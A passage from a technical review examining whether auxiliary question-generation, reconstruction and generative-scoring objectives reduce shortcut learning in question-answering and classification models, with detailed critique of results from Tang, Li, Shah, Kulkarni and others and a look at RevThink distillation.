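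Suppose there are eight candidate sentences, each with a prior of 1/8, and the generator assigns the question four times its average probability when given the right sentence. By the identity, the answering model should give that sentence a probability of 4 × 1/8 = 0.5. If a shortcut leads it to give 0.99, the two sides differ by a factor of 1.98, and the penalty is (ln 1.98)² ≈ 0.47. Training can reduce the penalty by making the answering model less confident or by making the question more probable under the generator. The penalty doesn't indicate which model is wrong. If both rely on word overlap to the same degree, the two sides are equal and the penalty is zero.

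Another problem is that Tang and colleagues compute the formula's two answer probabilities on different scales. They compute p(*a* | *q*) by comparing the right sentence with a sample of others, so it can be close to 1. But their p(*a*) is the probability of writing that exact sentence, which is tiny. At an assumed 6 nats per word, a 28-word sentence has a log-probability of −168. If the question has a log-probability of −66 by itself and −45 given the sentence, and the answering model gives the right sentence a probability of 0.9, the expression in brackets is −168 − 45 + 66 + 0.1, or about −147. Even if the generator gave the question a probability of 1, the expression would still be about −102. The penalty would therefore keep pushing the answering model to give the right sentence a lower probability. A small weight could limit the damage, but Tang and colleagues don't report the weights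 they used.

The gains were small. On sentences from SQuAD, the share of questions for which the model ranked a right sentence first rose from 77.4% to 78.1%, which is about 39 more questions out of 5,279. On MS MARCO it rose from 26.3% to 27.5%. A ranker that used only weighted counts of shared words scored 79.6% on SQuAD, higher than either version of the neural model. (The text of the paper describes word counting as hard to beat on MS MARCO and the joint method as the best on SQuAD, but the table shows the reverse.)

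Word overlap may explain the improvement. Tang and colleagues' answering model receives the number of shared words as an explicit input. They also found that, for questions only the jointly trained model answered correctly, its generator tended to produce more of the original question's words, such as "green" for a question about a green space. They believe this helps because the answering model learns to favour questions that resemble the generated ones. That preference could strengthen the shortcut, since counting shared words already works so well on this dataset.

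### Generating sub-questions for HotpotQA

Li and colleagues tested an extra question-generation loss against misleading passages, which neither of the two earlier groups did. They started with DFGN, the network introduced in *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019). DFGN first discards passages that seem irrelevant. BERT then encodes the question and the remaining passages as one text, and the network passes information between the people, places and other entities in the passages. Finally, it predicts the answer and the supporting sentences.

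Li and colleagues added a six-layer decoder to this model, initialising it from GPT-2, a pretrained language model. The decoder receives BERT's output and generates two simpler questions instead of the original one. HotpotQA has no such sub-questions, so they created them automatically. One example is "Kristine Moore Gebbie is a professor at a university founded in what year?"

1. A decomposition tool splits it into a part about the professor and a part about the founding year.
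2. A program inserts a question word into the first part, producing "Kristin Moore Gebbie be a professor at which university".
3. An existing answering model finds the answer, Flinders University.
4. The program inserts this answer into the second part, producing "Flinders University founded in what year?"

For a comparison question, the tool instead finds the two things being compared and the property they are compared on, and the program writes one sub-question about each thing. The decoder learns to generate both sub-questions in sequence, and training adds the decoder's loss to DFGN's without weighting.

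Li and colleagues then tested both versions on Jiang and Bansal's altered passages. These passages come in four variants, which differ in the number of altered copies and where they appear. Li and colleagues don't specify which they used.

| Version | Ordinary F1 | Adversarial F1 | Robustness drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 69.34 | 61.28 | 8.06 |
| DFGN with sub-question generation | 71.36 | 65.12 | 6.24 |
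| Difference | 2.02 | 3.84 | 1.82 |

The advantage under attack is 3.84 points, of which 2.02 were already present on ordinary data and only 1.82 come from a smaller drop. The exact-match advantage of 4.26 points splits evenly, with 2.13 from each source. Li and colleagues report the drops as percentages of each model's ordinary score, 11.62% and 8.74%, which makes the difference look larger.

The ordinary score for DFGN also didn't come from their own run, which reached 69.21. If the adversarial score came from that run, as seems likely, the drop was 7.93 and the reduction only 1.69. They don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. For scale, *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* reports that removing single components from DFGN lowered its F1 by between 1 and 2 points.

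Li and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to better understanding of the text. Their example is a question about who formed the South Korean boy group whose debut album was "2014 S/S". The right passages identify the group as WINNER and its founder as YG Entertainment. In the altered copies, a group called Juarez was formed by "YG Arthur" and one called Epic by "YG Republic". The extended model answered correctly, while the baselines chose a false answer. This is the behaviour Li and colleagues hoped for, but the example doesn't show that training the model to generate questions caused it.

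### Why the gain may not come from asking

The decoder can generate the sub-questions with little understanding of the passages. BERT's input includes the original question, so the leakage is complete, and the targets are mostly pieces of that question. In the example about Gebbie, the two sub-questions have 15 words. Of these, 13 occur in the original, ignoring a changed verb form and a misspelled name, and the other two are "which" and "Flinders". Sub-questions for comparisons are even closer to the original because they require no intermediate answer. Most of the extra loss therefore trains the model to rewrite the question, and only a few words depend on the evidence.

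Those few words may still be valuable, because "Flinders" gives the result of the first hop. HotpotQA's answer labels don't include that result, which came from a separate answering model. DFGN already learns from labels for the supporting sentences, but those labels don't identify Flinders University as the link between the passages. The gains fit this explanation. F1 rose from 69.14 to 71.67 on bridge questions but only from 69.48 to 69.59 on comparison questions, where exact match fell from 63.75 to 63.08.

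Jiang and Bansal had already tested extra supervision of this kind without generating any questions. They trained a one-hop and a two-hop network, and in some versions added a loss for predicting the supporting sentences. The two-hop network also learned to predict the bridge entity, the counterpart of Flinders University. These are exact match scores:

| Model | Ordinary | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
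| One-hop | 42.32 | 26.67 | 15.65 |
| One-hop, with supporting sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 | 9.12 |
| Two-hop, without bridge entity | 43.31 | 31.80 | 11.51 |
| Two-hop, with bridge entity | 47.68 | 34.71 | 12.97 |
| Two-hop, with bridge entity and supporting sentences | 46.41 | 32.30 | 14.11 |

Predicting supporting sentences reduced the one-hop network's drop by 6.5 points, over three times the reduction in F1 that Li and colleagues found, but didn't help the two-hop network. Bridge-entity labels raised both of the two-hop network's scores but slightly increased its drop, although the version without them also had differently arranged layers. Bridge-entity labels could therefore explain Li and colleagues' gain on ordinary questions more easily than their smaller drop. Li and colleagues didn't include the direct test, which would be to train DFGN to predict "Flinders University" without generating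 a sub-question.

They also did not compare question generation with any other extra task. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports results for 110 pairs of main and auxiliary tasks in computer vision. The extra task improved performance under attack in 90 pairs and ordinary performance in 70. Attacks on images differ from misleading passages, but because an extra task helped in most pairs, it is risky to credit a particular task when the only comparison is with no extra task.

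In question answering, the benefit of an extra task also depends on the artifact. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, the evidence is often in the first sentence of a passage. When Ho and colleagues added an unrelated sentence to each passage to disturb this pattern, exact match fell by 13.4% for a network trained only to answer and by 8.9% for one that also predicted supporting sentences and relations. On the altered questions, the answer-only network had the smaller fall, 48.5% compared with 53.6%. Ho and colleagues suggest that sub-questions might be better training targets than relations for such tests. Li and colleagues train on sub-questions, but they didn't test whether their model could answer them.

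The two versions may also differ in whether the encoder was trained. According to Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, the original DFGN kept its pretrained encoder fixed. Their own version of DFGN, which used a larger encoder, had a joint F1 (which combines answers and supporting sentences) of 63.75 with the encoder fixed and 73.93 with the encoder trained. Li and colleagues trained their shared encoder but don't report whether BERT was fixed in their baseline. If it was, their gain of 2.86 points in joint F1 could come entirely from training BERT, and the robustness might too.

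In the version published in 2023, Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on HotpotQA and didn't compare their model with the strongest systems. They explain that the decomposition tool was designed for HotpotQA and might not work well on other datasets.

### Attention and human judgements

Li and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each word's vector draws on other words. With the question generator, 79.51% of supporting sentences received more attention than without it. They take this as proof that the model focuses more on meaningful information.

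The figure counts how often attention increased, so a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. It also lacks a comparison with irrelevant sentences. Attention weights add up to one, but some of the weight goes to the question and to special tokens. If the extra training moved weight from these to the passages, most irrelevant sentences could have gained attention too. A share of about 80% would be informative only if the share for irrelevant sentences were much lower.

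Even a genuine shift towards the evidence might serve only the question generator, which uses the same encoder. Removing the supporting sentences and measuring how often the answer changes would be a more direct test. The accuracy of the model's predictions of supporting sentences is somewhat better evidence than attention, and it rose only from 82.12 to 83.33 F1. (For bridge questions alone, the table shows a fall from 84.44 to 81.16, but the first figure must be wrong, because the baseline's total is lower than its scores for both kinds of question.)

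Their other evidence comes from 16 volunteers in two groups of eight. For each of eight questions, the volunteers had to choose the right chain of reasoning from four options. The group given the generated sub-questions chose correctly 55 times out of 64 (85.94%) and took 543 seconds, while the group given the supporting sentences chose correctly 42 times (65.63%) and took 981 seconds. The sub-questions seem to be useful explanations for people, but the answering component doesn't use them, so they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

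### Requiring the regenerated question to yield the same answer

Shah and colleagues make the generated question affect the answering model more directly. In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. Theirs first predicts an answer *A*′ to the original question *Q*. A generator then uses the image and *A*′ to produce a new question *Q*′, and the same answering model answers *Q*′, giving *A*″. The loss has three parts:

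L = L_answer(*A*, *A*′) + 1.0 × L_question(*Q*, *Q*′) + 0.5 × L_cycle(*A*, *A*″)

where *A* is the right answer. The last part, the cycle loss, requires the model to answer its own version of the question correctly.

Bad generated questions would make this harmful, so a gate keeps a question only if the model answers it correctly or its vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original's. Shah and colleagues also turn on the cycle loss only after 5,500 training steps. They warn that the generator and the answering model could otherwise "cheat" by both producing undesirable outputs. For instance, the generator could write meaningless questions that the answering model had learned to map to the right answers.

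To measure robustness, Shah and colleagues collected three human rephrasings for each of 40,504 questions. Their consensus score for *k* is the share of all groups of *k* phrasings of a question in which the model answers every phrasing correctly. If the model gets three of a question's four phrasings right, it scores 3/4 for *k* = 1, 1/2 for *k* = 2, 1/4 for *k* = 3 and 0 for *k* = 4.

| Model | Consensus (*k* = 4), before and after | Accuracy on rephrasings, before and after |
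|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 34.47 → 42.55 | 51.22 → 52.58 |
| Pythia | 39.49 → 44.30 | 54.20 → 55.65 |
| BAN | 39.87 → 48.18 | 55.87 → 56.59 |

Consensus rose by 5 to 8 points, but accuracy on the rephrasings rose by no more than 1.5 points. The models gave only slightly more correct answers, but were more consistently correct across different phrasings of the same question.

Shah and colleagues added the three parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on ordinary questions:

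| Version | BUTD | Pythia | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 66.25 | 68.43 | 69.64 |
| With question generation | 66.83 | 68.58 | 69.69 |
| With cycle loss, no gate | 62.18 | 63.77 | 66.31 |
| With cycle loss and gate | 67.55 | 68.88 | 69.87 |

Question generation as an auxiliary loss improved performance by 0.05 to 0.58 points. Adding the ungated cycle loss then lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, and adding the gate more than reversed the drop. The intermediate versions have no consensus scores, so we can't tell whether question generation alone made the models more robust. It seems more likely that most of the benefit came from practice on reworded questions, since Shah and colleagues describe the cycle as a form of data augmentation.

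When Shah and colleagues added a loss that required Pythia to attend to the same parts of the image for both questions, its accuracy fell by 1.34 points. They suspect that so many different losses are hard to optimise together.

The generator never reads the original question, but it can get information about it from the predicted answer and from the parts of the image that the answering model attended to. When the generator was given unattended image features instead, Pythia's consensus still rose by 3.58 points, compared with 4.81 with attended features. Shah and colleagues compare the 3.58 with a gain of 8.08, but that figure is for BUTD, a different model.

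A model can also be consistent across phrasings and still rely on artifacts. For example, a model that answers "2" to every "How many" question can have a low cycle loss if the right answer is "2" and the generator produces another "How many" question. It also gets full consensus on such a question if the human rephrasings keep the words "How many". Shah and colleagues argue that models that can both ask and answer questions are less prone to shortcuts, but they didn't test theirs on data in which the usual answers had changed.

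## What classification experiments show about extra generative losses

No question-answering experiment has isolated the effect of an extra generative loss on shortcut learning. The best-controlled tests come from classification, where a model assigns one of a few labels to a text or an image. In these tests the model reconstructs its input, whereas a backward objective generates a question from a passage. The results are therefore evidence about how a generative loss affects shortcuts, but only indirect evidence about question answering.

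The usual measure is worst-group accuracy. Researchers group the test examples by label and by the feature behind the shortcut, then report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Two datasets recur below. Waterbirds contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background usually matches the bird. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must label as toxic or harmless. Its groups combine that label with mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, because a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

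### Which features reconstruction favours

*Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) begins with a problem small enough to work by hand. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two numerical features. The core feature is *y* plus random noise with a variance of 0.6. The spurious feature is *s* plus noise with a variance of 0.1, where *s* equals *y* in 900 of the 1,000 training examples and −*y* in the rest. The much lower noise in the spurious feature encourages a model to rely on it over the core feature.

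The extra task adds further noise, with a variance of 1, to both features and requires the model to recover the originals. Suppose the model estimates each original value *x* by multiplying the noisy value *x̃* by a weight *w*. Setting the slope of the average squared error to zero gives

*w* = E[*x* *x̃*] / E[*x̃*²] = E[*x*²] / (E[*x*²] + noise variance)

where E means the average. For each feature, E[*x*²] is its variance plus the square of its mean, and the means here are +1 and −1. The weights are therefore

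core: (0.6 + 1) / (0.6 + 1 + 1) = 1.6 / 2.6 ≈ 0.615

spurious: (0.1 + 1) / (0.1 + 1 + 1) = 1.1 / 2.1 ≈ 0.524

Reconstruction gives the core feature about 17% more weight, while a classifier trained only on the labels tends to rely more on the spurious one. But reconstruction favours the core feature here only because that feature varies more, and the formula does not depend on which feature determines the label. If the spurious feature had means of +2 and −2, its weight would be 4.1/5.1, or about 0.80, and reconstruction would favour the shortcut, as could easily happen with a conspicuous artifact.

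Natural images seem to be a case of this kind. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024), networks learned to classify small photographs after a filter had removed part of the information. Test accuracy was 45% when the filter kept the directions in which pixels vary most, with 90% of the total variance, and 55% when it kept the least variable directions, with only 20% of the variance. A network reduces reconstruction error most by learning the highly variable directions, so it learns the more useful ones last. Balestriero and LeCun found much less conflict between reconstruction and classification in images without backgrounds. They also prove that hiding parts of the image can reduce the conflict, but that adding Gaussian noise, as in the toy problem, does not.

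### Why the capacity of the shared layer decides the outcome

Even when reconstruction favours the core feature, the label predictor can still use the spurious one. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this with a shared layer that multiplies each feature by its own weight and passes the results to separate label and reconstruction outputs. They fixed the sum of the absolute values of the two shared weights at either 0.1 or 10, and counted the reconstruction loss ten times as heavily as the label loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

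| Training | Tight limit (0.1) | Loose limit (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 64.15 | 48.30 |
| Label and reconstruction | 94.02 | 0.00 |

Under the tight limit, the layer can't pass on both features strongly enough to reconstruct them well. Giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the other, so the reconstruction loss pushes the layer towards the core feature, and the label component has to rely mostly on that. Under the loose limit, the layer can pass on both features, and the label component can rely on the spurious one.

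A classifier that used only the spurious feature would also score about zero, because that feature has the same sign as *s* in 99.9% of cases and would give the wrong answer almost every time *s* and *y* disagree. The extra loss therefore made the model rely more on the shortcut than training on the labels alone did. The capacity argument explains why the shortcut can survive, but not this increased reliance.

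The score of 94.02 is higher than the stated data should allow. With a variance of 0.6, the core feature has the right sign in 90.2% of cases, which is the maximum expected accuracy for any classifier across four groups of equal size. If 0.6 is the standard deviation instead, the maximum is 95.2%, which is consistent with the score. Reading 0.1 as a standard deviation too would change the reconstruction weights to 0.576 and 0.502, which still favour the core feature.

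A large pretrained encoder is closer to the loose limit than to the tight one. It represents each word with hundreds of numbers, so it has room for both a shortcut and all the information needed to generate the question.

### Small and uneven gains on real data

For their main experiments, Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on text and a pretrained vision transformer on images. The extra task was the pretraining task of filling in hidden words or hidden parts of an image, using only examples from the classification dataset. They couldn't limit individual features as in the toy problem, so they added a penalty on the absolute values of the last shared layer's outputs. This penalty discourages large outputs but doesn't necessarily make the core and spurious features compete.

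The next table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. CivilComments-small is a 5% sample of CivilComments. "Group labels" means the researchers chose the best version of each model using labelled groups in the validation data. Otherwise, they chose it by average accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, group labels | CivilComments-small | CivilComments-small, group labels |
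|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 80.1 (4.6) | 85.4 (1.4) | 51.6 (5.6) | 67.4 (2.1) |
| With penalty | 82.0 (5.4) | 86.4 (1.4) | 51.6 (4.0) | 66.3 (1.6) |
| With reconstruction | 80.1 (4.6) | 85.3 (2.4) | 58.3 (6.6) | 68.5 (0.4) |
| With both | 83.3 (3.4) | 87.5 (2.7) | 53.7 (4.3) | 69.4 (1.7) |

On Waterbirds, reconstruction alone changed nothing. The identical standard deviations of 4.6 might be a copying error, but the scores with group labels are also nearly equal. On CivilComments-small without group labels, reconstruction helped more without the penalty (58.3) than with it (53.7), which is the opposite of what the capacity argument implies. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so chance could easily explain it.

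The combination of reconstruction and penalty beat label-only training in all four columns, by 2.0 to 3.2 points. None of these differences reaches two standard errors, and the two columns for each dataset aren't independent tests. The evidence for a real benefit is that the small differences are all in the same direction. By comparison, using group labels to choose the model raised the label-only score on CivilComments-small by 15.8 points.

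The gain looks larger on the full CivilComments dataset, where the score rose from 61.3 to 68.2, but Kulkarni and colleagues took the 61.3 from another team's published experiments, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another and can use negation words as a shortcut, the score rose from 67.6 to 69.7, and the same caveat applies. Training that directly minimises the loss on the worst group did better on all three datasets, most clearly on Waterbirds (93.9) and MultiNLI (78.0), but it requires group labels for every training example.

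The benefit disappeared when Kulkarni and colleagues trained the model to predict each next word, as a question generator does, instead of filling in hidden words. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-small was 50.9 without group labels and 67.3 with them, slightly below label-only training. They suspect that next-word prediction suits BERT poorly because BERT reads in both directions. A model pretrained to generate text might do better, but they didn't test one.

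The image experiments also included SimCLR, a task in which the model learns to match two altered copies of the same picture without reconstructing anything. It scored 84.0 and 87.2 on Waterbirds, about the same as reconstruction with the penalty, so the small gain on Waterbirds doesn't seem to be specific to generative losses.

The method also depended on pretraining. When the models started from random weights, training with both reconstruction and the penalty scored 1.65 on Waterbirds without group labels, compared with 4.5 for label-only training. On CivilComments-small, it scored 31.3 and label-only training scored 31.1. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that an untrained model doesn't learn to reconstruct well enough from such small datasets for the extra task to constrain the features it uses.

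### An extra loss compared with generative scoring

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared the two uses of a generative loss. (This is a different Li from the one whose team generated sub-questions for HotpotQA.) They trained a language model on CivilComments in three ways, with the same architecture and number of parameters. Here *x* is the comment and *y* its label.

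| Training objective | Role of the comment's probability | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(*y* given *x*) | None | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| p(*x*) and p(*y* given *x*) | Extra loss only | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| p(*x* given *y*) | Chooses the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

In the second version, a special token for the label comes after the comment. The model learns to predict the words without knowing the label, then predicts the label directly. In the third version, the label token comes before the comment, and the model learns to predict each word from the label and the earlier words. At test time it processes the comment twice, once after each label, and returns the label that makes the comment more probable.

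The two generative versions receive nearly the same training signal. By the chain rule,

log p(*x*) + log p(*y* given *x*) = log p(*y*) + log p(*x* given *y*)

so the losses differ only by log p(*y*), which depends on how common each label is. Both models must learn to predict every word of the comment, yet one has a worst-group accuracy of 35.4 and the other 61.4. An extra generative loss made no difference to reliance on the shortcut, and generative scoring made a large one. If the same holds for question answering, the result favours GQA's design over adding question generation to a shared encoder.

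Generative scoring compares less favorably with stronger discriminative models. An encoder-only model with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 53.3 and an overall accuracy of 90.6. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often during training raised its worst-group accuracy to 58.1, with overall accuracy at 90.1. Generative scoring was 3.3 points more accurate than this balanced model on the worst group, but 10.3 points less accurate overall.

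Part of the gain may also come from a shift in the decision threshold. Li and colleagues describe their text classifier as comparing the two likelihoods without multiplying them by the frequency of each label. Most comments in the dataset are harmless, so leaving out this factor makes the model more likely to label a comment toxic. That would raise accuracy on groups of toxic comments and lower ordinary accuracy. To test this, one could lower the discriminative model's threshold for "toxic" until its ordinary accuracy also fell to 79.8, then compare the two models' accuracy on their worst groups.

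The threshold can't explain the results on images, where generative scoring sometimes improved both measures. Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and chose the label that let the model predict the noise most accurately. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary network, and ordinary accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 88.8%. However, the diffusion model used a pretrained component to compress the images. With a simple compressor fitted to the dataset itself, its worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%, still almost twice the ordinary network's score.

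These networks otherwise started from random weights. The pretrained vision transformer of Kulkarni and colleagues scored 80.1 on the Waterbirds worst group with ordinary training, so pretraining alone can bring a discriminative model to about the same level. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model could therefore gain much less from generative scoring than the gap between 32.2 and 79.4.

### Gradients that persist without making the model robust

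Li and colleagues also measured the saturation that supporters of generative losses describe. During training on CivilComments, they recorded the average per-example gradient size separately for examples where the shortcut works and for toxic comments about Black people, where it fails. To compare models, they divided each model's gradients by its own average on the examples where the shortcut works, taken at the fifth pass through the data.

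In the discriminative model, gradients for examples where the shortcut works quickly fell almost to zero. Gradients for the other examples started high and decayed later, as the model fitted these exceptions. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and these grew slightly. This confirms that a generative model keeps learning from examples that a shortcut solves after a discriminative model has stopped.

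But persistent gradients aren't enough to make a model robust. The model trained with p(*x*) as an extra loss must also predict every word of every comment, and it can always make any given comment more probable. Its gradients therefore shouldn't vanish either, although Li and colleagues didn't plot them. It was still no more robust than the model trained only on labels.

### When the core feature is noisy

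Generative scoring has its own weakness, which Li and colleagues demonstrate with artificial data. The core feature equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases, and 1,024 more features are pure noise. They compared logistic regression, which learns the boundary between the labels directly, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell-shaped distribution to the examples with each label and picks the label that makes a new example more probable. LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands.

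Raising the standard deviation of the core feature to 0.6 reversed LDA's advantage. It then did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary data and on data where the shortcut fails. This happens because, when features are independent given the label, LDA weights each one by the difference between its two class means divided by its variance within a class. If the spurious feature is always +1 or −1, with class means of +0.8 and −0.8, that variance is 0.36.

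| Standard deviation of core feature | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 / 0.0225 = 88.9 | 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 2 / 0.36 = 5.6 | 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4 | 80% |

In the noisier case, even with unlimited training data, LDA would be right on only about 63% of examples where the two features conflict. Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers rely more on features that predict the label consistently, and the core feature isn't always the most consistent one.

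Generative scoring favours features that vary little once the label is known, whereas reconstruction as an extra task, as in the earlier example, favours features that vary a great deal. In the toy data of Kulkarni and colleagues, the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. By the same formula, LDA would give the core feature a weight of 3.3 and the spurious feature 3.5, and would classify only about 48% of the conflicting examples correctly. Success with one method on a dataset is therefore no evidence that the other would work there.

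Question answering may often resemble the noisy case. Crowdworkers can paraphrase a fact in many ways, so the true link between question and evidence varies, while exact word overlap can be more regular. A question generator might then learn to rely on the overlap. This is only an analogy, but it is consistent with GQA's weak results on adversarial sentences that reuse the question's words.

### Counterexamples in the training data

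An extra task can also reduce reliance on a shortcut by helping the model learn from the few training examples where the shortcut fails. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied this with extra classification tasks instead of generative ones. The main task was to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. Pairs with the same words usually do, so a model can learn to compare words. The test set, PAWS, includes pairs that have the same words but different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

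Training BERT on related datasets alongside the Quora data raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. The 364,000 Quora training pairs include a few hundred with identical words but different meanings. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 of these, accuracy fell to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. Removing similar examples from one of the extra datasets made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning more from these pairs in the Quora data.

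The extra tasks didn't help every model. On HANS, a test set for MultiNLI in which word overlap is a misleading cue, they raised BERT's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%, but RoBERTa's fell from 74.1% to 72.8%. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, and Tu and colleagues suggest that it already learned enough from the counterexamples in MultiNLI.

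If extra question generation works in the same way, it should help least where the shortcut never fails in training. Lewis and Fan used biased training sets of this kind, but they tested generative scoring, not an extra loss. Training time can also confound such comparisons. BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. If an extra loss leads developers to train for longer, it could therefore appear to reduce shortcut use when the longer training caused the reduction.

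Sharing an encoder can also introduce a new shortcut. In *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images of two handwritten digits side by side, where the relation between the digits differed between training and validation. One network learned to read both digits, and others only one. Joint training raised the share of the network's sensitivity that fell on the other task's digit from 26.1% to 32.8%, and validation accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.6%. The shared encoder has to represent both digits, so each output component can use that digit too.

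These were two classification tasks with deliberately correlated labels, so the size of the effect may not carry over to question generation. But the same risk exists there, because shortcuts can use some of the same information that a question generator needs, such as the answer's type.

### Challenges from 2025 and 2026

*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to replicating the CivilComments experiment. It compares label-first and label-last language models on nine text datasets, but it measures performance on ordinary test sets and randomly corrupted text, so it doesn't test the worst-group result. The label-last models did better when trained on all the data, but the label-first models usually did better with small training samples, where large label-first models also beat ordinary encoders. This supports the suspicion that GQA's lead on 1,000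 biased questions was partly due to the small amount of training data.

Kasa and colleagues also deleted random words until each model's F1 had fallen by 10%. Among 12-layer models, this required deleting 51.1% of the words for an ordinary encoder but only 37.8% for the label-first model. Random deletion doesn't test for shortcut learning, but the result shows that a model that scores every word can be more sensitive to damaged input than one that doesn't.

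A more direct challenge comes from Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*. They compared Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator used as a classifier, with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that matches images to captions and has the same text encoder. When they changed the colour or texture of the background, the generator's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.8% and 72.4%, while OpenCLIP's fell from 97.5% to 92.0% and 90.1%. (The text of the paper puts OpenCLIP's drop at about 2 points, but its table shows drops of 5.5 and 7.4.)

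In another test, each image showed one large object and one or more smaller ones, and the classifier had to reject a caption that misnamed one object. The generator was right 95.3% of the time when the error concerned the large object, but only 58.5% when it concerned a small one. OpenCLIP scored 99.7% and 76.8%. When an image contained two fruits in their natural colours, the generator matched the colour to the right fruit more often than OpenCLIP did, 21.2% of the time versus 11.2%.

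Fathi and colleagues attribute the classifier's reliance on size and background to its scoring rule, which adds up the reconstruction error over the whole image. A large background can therefore outweigh a small object that determines the right answer. The strong Waterbirds result, which seems to contradict this, involved different training. Li and colleagues trained on labelled birds, some of them on the wrong background, whereas Fathi and colleagues used a general image generator without further training.

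Question likelihood has the same weakness, because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in the question. As in the ABC example, the words that a distractor repeats can outweigh the few that identify the right answer.

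## Backward questions in the training of large language models

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. The forward objective then covers every word of the reasoning, so the loss can stay high even after a shortcut has made the final answer easy. This weakens the saturation argument, but researchers have still tried two versions of the backward idea on such models. One trains the model on new questions that reverse the original ones. The other rewards the model when a language model can reconstruct the question, or a hidden part of it, from the trained model's searches or answer.

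### How RevThink trains a student model

*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RevThink, a form of distillation in which a large "teacher" model writes training examples for a smaller "student". The teacher was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the students were Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The method starts from questions with known answers, such as how many apples John and Emma have in total if John has 3 and Emma has 2.

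1. The teacher writes forward reasoning, here 3 + 2 = 5. If its answer is wrong, the method discards the example.
2. The teacher reads the question and the right answer, then writes a backward question: John and Emma have 5 apples in total, and Emma has 2, so how many does John have?
3. The teacher writes backward reasoning to answer this new question, here 5 − 2 = 3.
4. The teacher checks that this last answer is correct and appears in the original question. The original gives John 3 apples, so the example stays. An answer of 4 would contradict it, and the method would discard the example.

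The student then trains on three losses with equal weight:

L = ⅓ [L(forward reasoning | question) + L(backward question | question) + L(backward reasoning | backward question)]

At test time the student receives only the original question and writes only forward reasoning, so the second and third terms are auxiliary losses. Chen and colleagues list Tang and colleagues' dual training as a forerunner.

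RevThink's backward question is a new one generated from the original, whereas the systems described earlier regenerate the original question from evidence or an answer. The student reads the whole original question, so it can copy "John", "Emma", "apples" and "2", but it has to work out the sum to predict "5" because only the teacher saw the answer. The backward-question loss therefore includes a small part of the forward objective, much as it did with "Flinders" in Li and colleagues' sub-questions. RevThink doesn't select evidence, so its results can't show whether a backward objective improves selection.

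### RevThink's accuracy and transfer

Chen and colleagues tested RevThink on 12 datasets. For eight of them, covering common sense, mathematics, tables, dates and inference between sentences, the student trained on examples from the same dataset. These are the average accuracies on those eight:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.55 | 46.80 |
| Teacher's forward reasoning | 56.08 | 54.65 |
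| Distilling Step-by-Step (reasoning plus a separate answer loss) | 56.26 | 54.73 |
| New questions written by the teacher | 56.56 | 54.29 |
| A second forward solution to each question | 57.49 | 56.65 |
| RevThink | 63.23 | 61.17 |

RevThink's average gain across the two student models was 13.53 percentage points over no training and 6.84 over training on the teacher's forward reasoning. The latter is the strongest distillation baseline according to the abstract, but Distilling Step-by-Step did slightly better, and RevThink's gain over it was 6.7 points. The gain over training with a second forward solution was 5.1 points.

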